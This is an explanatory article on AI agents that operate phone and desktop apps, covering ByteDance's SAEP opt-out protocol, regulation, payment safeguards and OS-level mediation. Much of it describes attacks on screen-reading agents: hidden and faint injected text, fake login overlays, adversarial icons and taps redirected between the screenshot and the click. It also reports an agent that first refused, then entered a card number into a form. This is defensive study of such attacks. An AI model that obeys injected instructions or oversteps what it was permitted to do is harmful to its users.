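ByteDance released a consumer version of the assistant on 14 September 2026, and a second phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale two days later. ByteDance also published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets developers tell the assistant that their app forbids all automation or restricts particular actions, such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content.

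For the first 30 days, the Doubao phone assistant operated only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps and apps whose developers had agreed. Phoenix Tech's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026) reports that the assistant would then gradually start operating other apps unless their developers had refused.

When the period ended on 14 October, 151 apps were on the list of refusals, according to Yicai's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone*. They included WeChat, Taobao, Alipay and the apps of two large banks and China's three biggest telecom operators. Tencent and its affiliates accounted for 65. Developers can still refuse, and Doubao promises to respond within three working days.

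The protocol gives developers a clear answer to point to if the assistant operates their app anyway, but it has weaknesses, several of which Yang Zishan collects in *授权分野、制度围栏，AI手机走到十字路口* (2026). Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, asks whether small developers will ever receive the notice, and who will compensate them for losses incurred before they refuse. Security researcher Sui Gang points to a clause under which the system's ability to enforce some restrictions depends on the software version.

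A refusal under SAEP, like a rule in robots.txt, also has no effect on another company's agent unless that company chooses to follow the protocol. But the company that wrote this rule also makes the agent, so it can build the refusal into the program that carries out the taps instead of relying on the model to refuse each time.

### What Chinese rules require

Under SAEP, silence counts as permission once the notice period ends. This is hard to reconcile with "dual authorisation", the principle that an agent needs consent from both the user and the app. Yang traces the principle to industry guidelines from December 2025, which also recommend that agents identify themselves in a way apps can verify.

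Yang reports that the Guangzhou Internet Court supported dual authorisation on 30 April 2026, when it issued an injunction in its first unfair-competition case about an AI agent. In August, China's payment industry association introduced a "know your agent" pact. A new industry standard for finance barred agents from operating a financial app's interface without the institution's permission. Work also began on a mandatory national standard.

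On 6 November, the industry ministry published a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with agents installed. Manufacturers must test how the agent works with the device and assess the risk of fraud before getting a network access licence. The agents should also have unique identity codes, according to National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). A code could help an app recognise an agent that presents it, but an ordinary injected tap doesn't carry one.

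The notice also encourages app developers to declare whether they consent to agents, according to Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). The report gives no rule for developers who make no declaration, the case that SAEP's critics worry about most.

Some lawyers reject dual authorisation. In *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026), Ji Wenchao argues that an agent acting on a user's instructions within the user's own account needs only the user's consent. Otherwise, a customer could lawfully press a button to search for flights but would need the app's permission to have an agent press it. Ji accepts that mass automation beyond what the user authorised is a legitimate concern for platforms, and that faking clicks on advertisements is fraud.

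A US court has taken a similar view of who is acting. Amazon sued Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon's website for users, and won a preliminary injunction. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction, reasoning that the users were accessing Amazon and the agent was their tool. The ruling concerns whether access is authorised, so it doesn't help a bank decide whether a customer meant to approve a particular payment.

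### Security or commercial rivalry

The banks have a good security argument. FintecDaily's *豆包手机想替你管钱，多家银行说“不”* (2026) reports that an employee of a bank in eastern China told reporters the bank had refused Doubao because of the risk to customers' money, possible leaks of sensitive data and uncertainty over who would be liable. It also quotes the analyst Liu Xingliang, who points out that a wrong tap is usually easy to correct, but a transfer or share trade may be impossible to reverse.

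Apps also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, warns in SMU's *Why ByteDance's AI phone hit a wall* that agents threaten apps' advertising revenue because people spend less time in the apps. If an agent compares prices and places an order, its user may never see the advertisements. Varakantham suggests that apps could charge agents for access or share revenue with them.

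At a seminar reported by Ning Jiayan in *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外* (2026), two lawyers argued that apps block AI assistants mainly for commercial reasons and that security is often only the public explanation. Most participants still accepted extra checks for payments.

The list of refusals supports both explanations. Banks have an obvious reason to refuse, since they hold their users' savings. DeepSeek and Kimi don't hold savings, but they compete with Doubao as AI assistants, which gives them an obvious reason too. With its game Honor of Kings, Tencent could be worried about cheating, lost revenue or both.

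Alipay's own assistant, Abao, weakens the purely technical objection to simulated taps. Zhang Ying's *阿宝、小微和豆包* (2026) describes how Abao reads the screen and simulates taps in services inside Alipay that don't offer it a direct interface. Once a user switches to the AI version, Abao is allowed to use all of these services by default. Alipay evidently doesn't consider simulated taps too dangerous in themselves. But it controls both Abao and the app around it, and can require separate confirmation for payments, which it can't require of the Doubao assistant.

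Blocking a whole phone is also a crude security measure. On 24 September, NaviX Ultra owners reported that when they signed in to Honor of Kings, the game warned them about their device and logged them out. Doubao said its assistant hadn't done anything in the game, and nobody has confirmed the cause. If the game was rejecting the phone itself, it was shutting out people who played the game themselves.

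### Checks that don't rely on taps

An app can let an agent do routine work and ask for stronger evidence before a payment or login. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *ActReal* that banking, payment and identity apps typically have several protections that don't depend on whether a touch is real. These protections differ in how much they depend on the agent's maker.

| Check | Who enforces it | Does it need the agent maker's cooperation? |
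|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint or face check tied to a signature | Secure hardware and the server | No |
| Button on a separate security key | The key and the server | No |
| Transfer limits and risk scoring | The server | No |
| Dialog that agents can't reach | The operating system | Only if the agent's maker also controls the system |
| Refusal through SAEP | The agent's software | Yes |
| Handover to the user | The agent's software | Yes |

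A fingerprint check is strongest when the server requires cryptographic proof of it. For a bank transfer, this can work as follows:

1. The server sends the phone the amount, the recipient and a random number that it will accept only once.
2. The phone displays the payment and asks for a fingerprint.
3. If the fingerprint matches, secure hardware signs the data with a key that never leaves it.
4. The server checks the signature before it sends the money.

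An injected tap can't replace the finger in step 2. The protection is weaker if the phone accepts a PIN instead, since an agent that knows the PIN may be able to type it. A security key that requires a physical press of its own button avoids that problem and also works against an external agent such as HIDAgent.

Neither method proves that the user understood the payment. Someone who expects to approve a £20 taxi fare may touch the sensor without noticing that the screen shows £200. Displaying the amount and recipient in a dialog that the agent can't alter helps, but the user still has to read it.

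Server-side limits cap the damage, as in the earlier bank example. Risk scoring can be more selective, for example by delaying a large transfer to a new recipient. Wang and colleagues recommend combining signals such as the network, the device's link to the account, changes in location and past behaviour. An agent on the customer's usual phone at home will look normal on several of these measures, so the server will intervene only if the transaction itself looks unusual.

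As a further safeguard, WeChat's assistant has a separate payment card for AI use, which Zhang describes as a way to isolate the assistant's payment permissions. A mistake by the agent should then affect only what that card can pay for, not the rest of the user's wallet. The assistant also doesn't post to a user's social feed or send messages in bulk.

Operating systems can put sensitive dialogs where agents can't click them. When a Windows program asks for administrator rights, Windows by default shows the request on a secure desktop, a separate screen that ordinary programs can't capture or send input to. Android's Computer Control, a framework for agents, also blocks some dialogs. But the Windows dialog still appears on the monitor and accepts input from a physical keyboard, so an external agent that imitates a keyboard could answer it.

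### Handing control back to the user

Some agents stop before a sensitive step and let the user finish. Gemini does this when it operates Android apps, according to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*. Gemini runs the app in a virtual phone environment on the device, where the user can watch its progress. It may ask the user to take control to enter a password or payment details, sign in, create an account or complete a purchase. For less sensitive steps, such as messaging a driver or changing a delivery address, it aims to ask for confirmation.

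This spares the user from supervising every tap and can keep passwords out of the chat. But the app's developer can't make Gemini stop. Google says Gemini "may" hand over control, warns that it could complete a purchase without permission, and holds the user responsible for its mistakes.

Recognising when to hand over to the user is difficult too. A password field is an obvious signal, but an app with a saved card may take payment through a button marked "Continue". If the model decides when to stop, it has to work out what that button does. The program around the model could instead apply a fixed rule, such as handing over before any tap on an app's checkout page, but it would need to identify that page reliably.

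Sacks reports that Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University wants common standards under which Doubao would detect a risky action and return control to the user. The bank employee quoted by FintecDaily suggests a biometric check whenever a simulated tap reaches a payment button. The phone would have to send the bank a signal that the tap was simulated, which would be unnecessary if the bank required a fingerprint for every payment.

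## Instructions hidden in screen content

A fingerprint check can stop an agent from paying without its user's approval, but most of an agent's actions don't require such a check. The agent chooses its actions based on what it reads on the screen, and strangers write much of that text, so a hotel review, an email or an advertisement can carry a prompt injection.

Several defences against prompt injection rely on the structured layer, because markup records whether the browser displays a piece of text and can show which part of the page it belongs to. A screenshot lacks that information, but it also leaves out any text that the browser doesn't display, which protects a pixel-only agent from attacks that hide instructions in that text.

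### Defences that use a page's structure

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotels, and an attacker has planted an instruction on one hotel's page. If the agent reads markup, the program around the model can intervene in three ways before the model receives the page:

1. It can strip hidden elements, which removes instructions that the attacker has concealed from human visitors.
2. It can filter the remaining text for passages that look like commands to an agent.
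3. It can label content by its origin, for example by passing on a review as text from a third party, so that the model or a fixed rule can refuse to take orders from it.

Stripping is the most predictable of these because the browser can determine what it displays. A filter has to infer the writer's intent, and a label works only if the model or the program acts on it.

In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much filtering the model's input helps. They ran six open-source web agents with seven models on 158 prompt injection tasks and 187 tasks with deceptive page designs. They placed the injections in visible form text, hidden text, accessibility attributes, links and long passages. Each attack had a harmless version that required the same clicks, so the researchers could exclude cases where an agent avoided the attack only because it couldn't operate the page.

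One of the agents, Agent-E, extracts only the text and elements that seem relevant to its task. By the researchers' measure, it stopped 79% of the web attacks while reading the page, compared with at most 16% for any agent that used screenshots.

However, most of this difference doesn't come from the filter. In a test of 100 tasks with GPT-4o, showing Agent-E every element on the page reduced the share it stopped while reading only from 56.9% to 50.7%. The model that interprets the extracted text probably accounts for some of the difference, since it also warns about suspicious fields.

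Giving the planner the user's original request was simpler and had a larger effect, and it works with screenshots too. Agent-E's planner originally received only another model's summary of the task. When the researchers added the user's request, the share of remaining attacks that the planner stopped rose from 19.4% to 43.6%. Skyvern 1.0, which uses screenshots, already compares its plans with the user's goal and had the lowest injection rate of the six agents, at 8.0%.

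The same experiments show how an agent can lose an origin label even when it works with text. In Agent-E, one model sometimes summarised a malicious instruction from the page as a step in the plan, and another model then carried out the step as if it were trusted. A label helps only if the program attaches it to everything derived from the page.

### What a screenshot removes

The place where an attacker puts an instruction determines which agents receive it.

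| Where the instruction is | DOM-reading agent | Pixel-only agent | What a structural defence can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the page doesn't display | Receives it | Doesn't receive it | Strip it |
| An accessibility attribute or a link's address | Receives it | Normally doesn't receive it | Strip it if the task doesn't need it |
| A visible review or message | Receives it | Receives it | Label it, but only in text |
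| Words inside a picture | Normally doesn't receive them | Receives them | Nothing, unless the program also reads the picture |
| Text too faint for a person to notice | Receives it | Often receives it | Check the text's colour and transparency |

In the first two rows, a pixel-only agent is safer than an agent that reads the DOM without a filter, and the attacker has no filter to evade. A hybrid agent doesn't have this advantage, and a pixel-only agent loses it if it opens the page's source code.

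In the last three rows, the attacker's words appear in the same image as the page's own. For example, a mail service's API returns the sender, subject and message as separate fields, so a program can mark the message as untrusted. In a screenshot, the message appears in the same picture as the mail app's buttons and warnings, and the sender can make part of it look like a warning from the app.

The program can still label the whole screenshot as untrusted, but a single label is of little use when the agent has to click the "Book" button and ignore the review next to it. Seip and colleagues' masking system avoids this problem by going back to the accessibility tree to decide which regions to trust.

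### Searching an image for instructions

A filter can read a screenshot directly, and recent results suggest that this works better than expected. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 38,675 pairs of web pages, each an attacked page and a clean copy. Most of the injections came from live websites. They produced every page as HTML, simplified text (Markdown), an accessibility tree and a screenshot, and checked that each injection appeared in all four. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the format itself, rather than the effect of text being hidden in some formats.

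They scored detectors by F1, which is high only if a detector catches most attacks and most of its alarms are correct.

| Detector | Best F1 on a text format | F1 on screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83.2 | 78.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78.4 | 37.5 |

BrowseSafe-Guard consists of two small models trained to detect injections, one for text and one for images. The other three are general-purpose models prompted to do the same. Larger models did better on text. GPT-6 Astra scored between 91.3 and 91.6 but flagged about one clean page in seven. The researchers didn't test it on screenshots.

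The image detector wrongly flagged 6.1% of clean pages. An agent that visited 17 clean pages would get about one false alarm on average, which is a lot if each alarm stops the task. The detector also judges the page as a whole. With markup, a program could test each element and delete only the suspicious one, but with a screenshot it would first have to work out where each piece of content begins and ends.

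Asking the agent's own model to watch for injections is less reliable than detection tests suggest. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases in which a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page in the detection test, where its only job was to look for attacks.

### Instructions in plain sight

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tests visual prompt injection, in which the attacker's instruction is visible on the screen. A person would usually notice it, so the attacker relies on the user not watching.

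Cao and colleagues (2025) built copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging app and an email client, and wrote 306 test cases. In each case, the user asks for something ordinary, such as the cheapest pair of glasses. The agent then encounters a pop-up, message or email with instructions to do something else, such as share or delete a private file. Three language models voted on whether each attack had succeeded, and the majority verdict matched human labels 95% of the time.

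Two of the eight agents were Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 in Anthropic's computer-use framework, which relies on screenshots. The other six were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 in Browser Use, which also reads the page's structure. The highest success rate for an attack was 51% against the screenshot-based agents and 100% against the Browser Use agents.

These figures might suggest that screenshots are safer, but the model that appears in both groups tells a more complicated story.

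| Site | Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's framework | Sonnet 3.7, Browser Use |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 31.7% | 100.0% |
| Booking.com | 36.7% | 98.3% |
| BBC News | 16.7% | 96.5% |
| Messaging | 46.2% | 16.7% |
| Email | 37.2% | 36.7% |

Anthropic's framework included a prompt-injection classifier, while Browser Use did not. The two groups also ran different cases. The gap on the first three sites therefore can't be attributed to how the agents saw the page. On the messaging site, the result is reversed.

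The researchers also added a warning about such attacks to the models' standing instructions. The warning lowered the attacks' success rate in some combinations of model and site and raised it in others. The user's task mattered far more. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when it was replying to emails, but in 17% when it was only summarising them. An instruction to send something seems less out of place when the agent is already writing messages.

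### Results on newer models

The models in VPI-Bench date from 2024 and 2025. Simple injections rarely succeed against newer models, at least in text. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) reports results on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents read text returned by tools. Attacks with a fixed goal succeeded on the first attempt in 0.7% of cases against Claude Opus 5, 0.8% against GPT-5.6 Sol and none against Gemini 3.7 Flash.

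Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker aimed for a wrong result close to the user's own task. Within three attempts, such attacks succeeded in 7.5% of cases against Opus 5, 10.9% against Gemini 3.7 Flash and 32.4% against GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits the email result in VPI-Bench.

Injections also succeed more often when attackers can revise them. Chen and colleagues replayed injections from their benchmark against seven models, and at most 4% succeeded. They then let a program rewrite each injection up to 63 times in response to the agent's behaviour. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and at least 79% against the other five. Rates were lower for attacks that had to change something instead of just corrupting an answer, at 8% for Sonnet 5 and 29% for GPT-5.5.

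Wu and colleagues report the most recent figures for agents that work from screenshots. They tested two commercial systems in their default form. Prompt injections succeeded in 14.3% of cases against Google's computer-use tool with Gemini 3.7 Flash, and in 16.7% against Anthropic's with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Deceptive designs succeeded in 25.5% and 22.1% of cases, respectively. Some of the injections were in hidden text that a screenshot doesn't show, so the rates for visible instructions alone may be higher. None of these studies includes screenshot attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

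Some of the attacks contained no instruction. In one, a page for choosing courses included a field for a credit card number, and agents filled it in. For SeeAct, an agent that uses screenshots, the injection tasks without planted text worked about as often as those with it (50.0% and 49.4%). A filter that looks for commands can't catch these attacks, so the agent has to check whether the field makes sense for the task.

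An agent that first refuses a request can still comply after repeated attempts at the task. When a job application asked for a card number, Skyvern 1.0 at first refused to enter one. It then failed to notice that the form had gone through and kept trying. After several attempts, it decided that the field was necessary and entered the number, although its instructions against sharing sensitive information hadn't changed.

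### Text that people can't see

An attacker who can draw on the screen can also display text that the model sees but the user does not. Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested this in *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) on five open-source frameworks that control an Android phone from a computer: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. They assumed that the user had installed a malicious app, and ran seven attacks with 20 trials for each framework.

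Three of the attacks target what the agent sees:

- The app lays very faint text over the whole screen. The researchers tried this on six vision models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and each model read the text in at least 18 of 20 trials at every level of faintness.
- The app draws text in the rounded corners of the display. The screenshot is a full rectangle, so it includes pixels that the phone's casing hides from the user. All five frameworks picked up the text.
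- The app covers WeChat's login page with a copy. Every framework typed the user's credentials into the copy in all 20 trials.

In the first two results, success meant only that the model had read the words, not that it had obeyed them, and the text in the first test was a harmless sentence. The claim that people can't see the faintest text is based on a threshold from earlier research. Still, a hidden instruction can't work unless the model reads it, and the researchers also demonstrated a complete attack. They combined faint text with an altered screenshot and got AppAgent to run a command on the computer that controlled the phone.

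The altered-screenshot attack exploited another weakness. Four of the frameworks save each screenshot in the phone's shared storage before copying it to the computer, so a malicious app can change the file in between. This worked in at least 19 of 20 trials. MobA avoided it by sending the image straight to the computer.

MobA is also the only hybrid agent of the five, but its access to the screen's structure didn't protect it from the fake login page or the hidden text. Zhang and colleagues point out that Android gives such agents no trusted sign that a dialog really comes from the system. A good forgery can fool a person too, but a person may wonder why the login page appeared.

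The researchers propose several countermeasures without testing them. A program could black out the corners of each screenshot and increase its contrast, which would either wash out faint text or make it obvious. It could also check which app is in front before typing a password. They warn that asking the user to confirm sensitive actions may not help if the model decides which actions are sensitive, because the attack changes what the model sees.

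### Images that mislead without words

Other attacks contain no text. In a pixel perturbation attack, a program adjusts the pixels of an image until a particular model responds as the attacker wants. *AgentHijack* (2026) applies this to agents that control a desktop. The attacker controls one image on a web page that the agent may visit, and the attack counts as successful only if the agent changes something on the computer, such as a configuration file. A text filter would not detect this attack, and the markup shows only an ordinary image.

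The main limitation is that *AgentHijack*, in its main experiments, optimises each image on the same model that it attacks. This usually requires access to a model's internal calculations, which companies don't reveal for their commercial models. Cao and colleagues also note that an earlier pixel attack, WebInject, targeted only single steps, whereas an attacker usually needs an agent to complete several.

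In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) misled models without that access. Their program adds ordinary icons to a screenshot, close to the button the agent should click but not covering it. They tested 19 models on 885 screenshots. On the models hardest to fool, carefully chosen icons caused 3.5 to 6.9 times as many wrong clicks as random ones. Icons chosen to fool one model worked almost as well on others.

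Usually the agent misses its target, which is less serious than obeying an attacker. But after a first success, models clicked the added icon itself in more than 15% of further trials, compared with under 1% for random icons. The test used single clicks on still images, so it doesn't show how often an agent would notice the mistake in its next screenshot and recover.

### The gap between the screenshot and the click

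All the attacks so far change what appears in the agent's screenshot. An attacker can also change the screen after the agent takes the screenshot but before it clicks, so that the click lands on something else. This can happen by accident too. An agent about to send a message may answer a phone call instead, because the call screen appeared while it was processing the screenshot.

In *Mind the Gap*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured delays of 4.2 to 15.4 seconds between screenshot and action in Android agents. They then tested whether a malicious app could exploit the delay against six open-source agents. The app shows the agent a harmless screen with a button, waits for the agent to take a screenshot, and then brings another app to the front, so the agent's tap lands on a button in the second app. The malicious app needed no sensitive permissions because Android lets one app open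 another in this way.

Redirecting a single tap worked every time. The attack succeeded on at least 10 of 15 tasks with each agent, and on all 15 with two of them. The tasks included sending a text message, installing an app and buying something online. Longer attacks were possible because agents try to recover when something unexpected happens. An agent that ended up in the wrong app often went back to the malicious one and continued, which gave the attacker another tap to redirect.

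Four of the six agents could read the screen's structure as well as its image, but they were still vulnerable because they sent their taps as coordinates. An agent that sends a "press" action to a specific element in a specific app should be harder to redirect, since that element won't be in the app that has replaced the intended one.

The existing protections that Qian and colleagues examined did poorly:

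- Malware scanners found nothing. None of the 67 engines on VirusTotal flagged the app, because it contains no harmful code and the agent performs the harmful action.
- Confirmation dialogs worked until the attacker prepared for them. Agents declined an unexpected request to delete files in 59 of 60 trials. When the malicious app had first displayed a plausible reason for it, they accepted in 34 of 60.
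- Restricting an agent to certain apps made the attack more reliable. The agent treated the unexpected app as an error and hurried back to the permitted one, which was the attacker's.

### Checking the screen again

The obvious remedy is to check the screen again just before clicking. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, tested this on a Linux desktop. With Claude Opus 4.6, the delay between screenshot and action averaged 6.5 seconds over ten tasks and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2 seconds. Xu assumed that the attacker already had a program running on the same desktop. This is a stronger assumption than Qian and colleagues make, since such a program could do a good deal of damage by itself.

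Xu's defence takes a second screenshot just before the click. It checks the area around the target for changes, then the rest of the screen, then the list of open windows, and cancels the click if it finds a suspicious change. The table shows how often each attack succeeded without the defence, and whether the defence stopped it.

| What changes after the screenshot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus | With the second check |
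|---|---|---|---|---|
| A window covers the whole screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% | Stopped almost every time |
| A window appears over the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% | Stopped every time |
| An invisible element covers the web page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% | Almost never stopped |

Xu had placed the window where Claude tends to click, and Qwen clicked slightly lower, so Qwen's 0% doesn't mean it detected the attack. An attacker who knew which model the agent used could move the window.

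The check takes less than a tenth of a second and raised no false alarms in 30 attack-free trials on a quiet desktop. But it reacts to small changes anywhere on the screen, so a video or a moving advertisement could make it cancel legitimate clicks. A short interval also remains between the second screenshot and the click.

The check misses the invisible element because the two screenshots are identical. The agent clicks "Place Order", the element on top receives the click, and the browser sends the form to the attacker. Adding more screenshots wouldn't help. Xu suggests also comparing the DOM before and after, but hasn't built this. The model could still work only from pixels if the program around it checked which element would receive each click and where the form would go.

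## Operating systems as intermediaries between agents and apps

A check that runs in the agent's own software protects an app only if the agent's developer builds it in. OS-level mediation moves the checks into the operating system, which controls and records what an agent may see and do in other apps.

Android has two systems of this kind, which give app developers very different degrees of control. Computer Control lets an assistant operate an app's ordinary screen, while AppFunctions lets an agent call functions that the app's developer has written for that purpose.

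### Computer Control step by step

Computer Control is for assistants that the phone's manufacturer installs before selling it, such as Gemini. If a user asks for last week's groceries again, Android Developers' *Android Computer Control* describes a session that would go like this:

1. The assistant asks Android for a session. It needs a privileged permission called `ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL`, and it can name up to six target apps, which it uses one after another. Android allows only one active session at a time.
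2. Android shows the user a dialog asking whether the assistant may automate the grocery app.
3. If the user agrees, Android runs the app on a virtual display, a screen that exists only in software. The user can go on using the phone's real screen.
4. The assistant takes screenshots of the app and sends it taps, swipes and text.
5. The assistant hands control to the user when a step needs a person, such as confirming the order. The user can also take over without waiting for this.

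According to the developer utzcoz, who analysed Android's source code in March 2026, the dialog offers "Allow", "Don't Allow" and "Always Allow", and the last choice lets the assistant start later sessions without asking. Android won't start a session while the phone is locked, and it ends the session if the assistant crashes. The user can watch a copy of the virtual display in a "live view" window and touch it to take control. The code utzcoz analysed allowed five sessions at once, but Google's newer guide allows one, so other details may have changed too.

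The code also has a strict mode in which only the target apps can open on the virtual display. In either mode, Android blocks the component that shows its permission dialogs from opening there. An assistant therefore can't tap "Allow" to give the grocery app access to the user's contacts.

The separate display should prevent some accidents, such as the agent capturing a private message in a screenshot when it pops up on the user's screen. Strict mode should also make it harder for a malicious app to redirect a tap by bringing another app to the front, as in Qian and colleagues' attack, because both apps would have to be on the list of targets.

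The screen can still change between the screenshot and the click, while the model is deciding what to do next. Two seconds after a tap, or three seconds after an app launch, Android signals that the screen has settled, as long as the assistant has done nothing else in the meantime. This signal is only a timer and doesn't check whether the app has finished loading.

Inside a target app, the assistant can see whatever the app displays. It may also receive the virtual display's accessibility tree as well as pixels, according to the code described in aospbooks' *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*. Google's guide mentions only screenshots and doesn't explain whether `accessibilityDataSensitive` would hide a marked field from an assistant that reads the tree.

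### Whether secure windows stay blank

With Computer Control, a bank most needs to know whether a secure window appears in the assistant's screenshots. The answer is in neither Google's guide nor utzcoz's analysis.

Whether `FLAG_SECURE` hides an app from Gemini should depend on whether Android treats Computer Control's virtual display as secure. In the source code, the display is "trusted", which is a separate property. If the display isn't secure, Gemini should see a blank area and would have to hand the app to the user. If it is secure, the flag gives no protection from the assistant. A bank that relies on the flag would have to test this on each version of Android.

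In *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a similar product, ByteDance's Doubao assistant, which also runs apps on virtual displays. They found that one of its components held both permissions at issue in the earlier dispute, `READ_FRAME_BUFFER` and `CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT`. But when the assistant tried to screenshot a protected page, it failed.

So the critics were right about the permissions, and ByteDance's account of the assistant's behaviour was accurate, at least for the version the researchers tested.

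### How AppFunctions works

With AppFunctions, the agent doesn't need to see the app at all. For example, a user of a Galaxy S26 phone can ask Gemini for pictures of their cat from Samsung Gallery, and Gemini displays the photos without opening the gallery. A call goes through five steps:

1. The app's developer declares a function, such as a photo search, and Android indexes its description so that agents can find it.
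2. The agent asks Android to run the function and supplies the search terms.
3. Android checks that the caller is the app it claims to be, that company policy allows the call, that the agent has permission to use this app's functions, and that the function is switched on.
4. Android starts the app's function service and gives it the search terms, along with the agent's package name and signing certificate.
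5. The app returns the result, and Android records the call.

The agent can't skip step 3 by calling the app directly, because the function service accepts calls only from Android itself.

Android's permission check uses a list of approved agents, identified by name and certificate, and a separate grant for each pair of agent and app. aospbooks explains that the system can grant access in advance and that the user can grant or refuse it. A user's refusal overrides the advance grant.

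The log records which agent called which app, when, and for how long. It can also record whether a user's question or a scheduled task led to the call, but the agent supplies that information. Android keeps the entries for seven days.

In the versions that utzcoz and aospbooks describe, the log has no field for the function's name or its arguments. If a customer disputed a transfer, the log could show that Gemini had called the bank's app at 3:12 p.m., but not that the call was a request to send £400 to a particular person. The bank would have to keep its own record of the request.

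### What an app can refuse

Google is open about the difference between the two systems. In Android Developers' *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system*, it tells developers that they are "fully in control" with AppFunctions, but that with Computer Control "the OEM-preloaded assistant is in control". (An OEM is a device manufacturer.)

| What the developer or company wants | AppFunctions | Computer Control |
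|---|---|---|
| Keep all agents out | Declare no functions | No documented setting |
| Accept one agent and refuse another | Check the agent's name and certificate | No documented setting |
| Allow searches but not payments | Declare only the search function | Protect the payment by other means, such as a fingerprint check |
| Keep a balance private | Leave it out of the result | Mark the window as secure, with an undocumented effect |
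| Block agents on company phones | Set a company policy | No such policy in the March 2026 code |

Refusing access through app functions (middle column) doesn't block access through Computer Control (right-hand column). An app whose developer declares no functions in order to keep agents out looks the same to Gemini as one whose developer hasn't added any yet, and Google intends Computer Control for apps without functions. utzcoz found no connection in the code between the two systems, so a user who refuses an agent access to an app's functions may still see a dialog asking to automate the same app.

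A target app needs no changes to work with Computer Control. This helps users whose favourite app exposes no functions to agents, but it also means the developer never has to agree. ByteDance's SAEP protocol at least lets developers refuse by adding their apps to a list.

Google has started cautiously. In February 2026, Android Developers announced an early preview on the Galaxy S26 and some Pixel 10 phones, limited to selected food delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps in the US and Korea. Those categories don't include banking, but Google chose them, and the guide leaves such limits to the assistant.

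### Excluding apps from Siri AI

In iOS 27.2, Apple lets users block Siri, Search and suggestions from using an app by adding it to the Excluded Apps list. Until that update in October 2026, neither users nor developers could stop Siri AI from reading a particular app's screen, according to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2*.

The list is easy to understand because excluding an app also removes features. If a user excludes Messages, Siri AI can no longer read messages aloud or reply to them. The same update gave Siri AI access to more data, including voicemails, Safari history and photos attached to messages, so users who leave the list empty now share more with it.

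Exclusion may also keep an app's content off Apple's servers. Siri AI handles some requests on the phone and sends others to the cloud, without showing the user which. If Siri can't read an app, it shouldn't be able to send that app's content anywhere.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had asked for something similar, a permission for AI access to each app, like the existing one for location. It also wanted a mode that keeps all AI processing on the device, which Samsung offers.

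Google's controls for Gemini are more scattered. Gemini's Connected Apps feature works only with apps that support it, and Signal doesn't. But a separate setting, Device Assistance, lets Gemini read notifications from every app. EFF expects that most people have this setting on, because basic features such as timers need it. With it on, Gemini may still receive the text of a Signal message through a notification.

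### Agent accounts in Windows

In a preview that began in November 2025, Windows 11 gives an agent its own user account and its own desktop session, which Microsoft calls an agent workspace. An administrator has to turn the feature on. The agent can work in the background with the apps available to its account and with some of the user's folders, such as Documents and Downloads.

A separate account lets Windows apply its ordinary file permissions to the agent and distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. A separate desktop should keep whatever the user has open out of the agent's screenshots. Like Computer Control, though, the workspace separates the agent from the user's screen but doesn't hide the contents of the app the agent is using, such as the salaries in a spreadsheet it opens.

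Nothing forces an agent to use the workspace. An agent running as an ordinary program in the user's own account can still capture the user's screen and inject clicks without asking.

### Signal's two requests

Signal wants the app's developer to make the decision. Whittaker asks system makers for the opt-out from AI access described earlier and for better documentation of how their agents obtain and process data.

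None of the systems above meets the first request. AppFunctions comes closest because developers can choose not to take part, but opting out leaves the screen, files and notifications accessible. Apple's exclusion list covers Siri's access more broadly, but the user, not the developer, decides what goes on it.

A developer's opt-out could also shut out disabled users who rely on an assistant, unless those users could turn it off, as they can with Signal's screenshot block. An opt-out would be harder to defend if a shopping app used it to stop customers comparing its prices, but the technical setting would work the same way whatever the developer's motive.

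Signal's second request is easier to grant. For example, Google could settle the uncertainty about secure windows in Computer Control with one sentence in its guide. Whittaker also argues that both requests are still necessary with confidential computing, which protects data while a server processes it, because the company that runs the system still decides how much privacy users get.

### AOHP and the data vault

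Researchers have gone further by redesigning the phone's operating system around agents. The Android Open Harness Project (AOHP) is an open-source version of Android that Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AOHP*, built at Tsinghua University, Peking University and the University of Hong Kong. It keeps Android's apps and hardware support and adds three components:

- Service composition combines functions from several apps into one interface, for example a shopping page that searches several stores.
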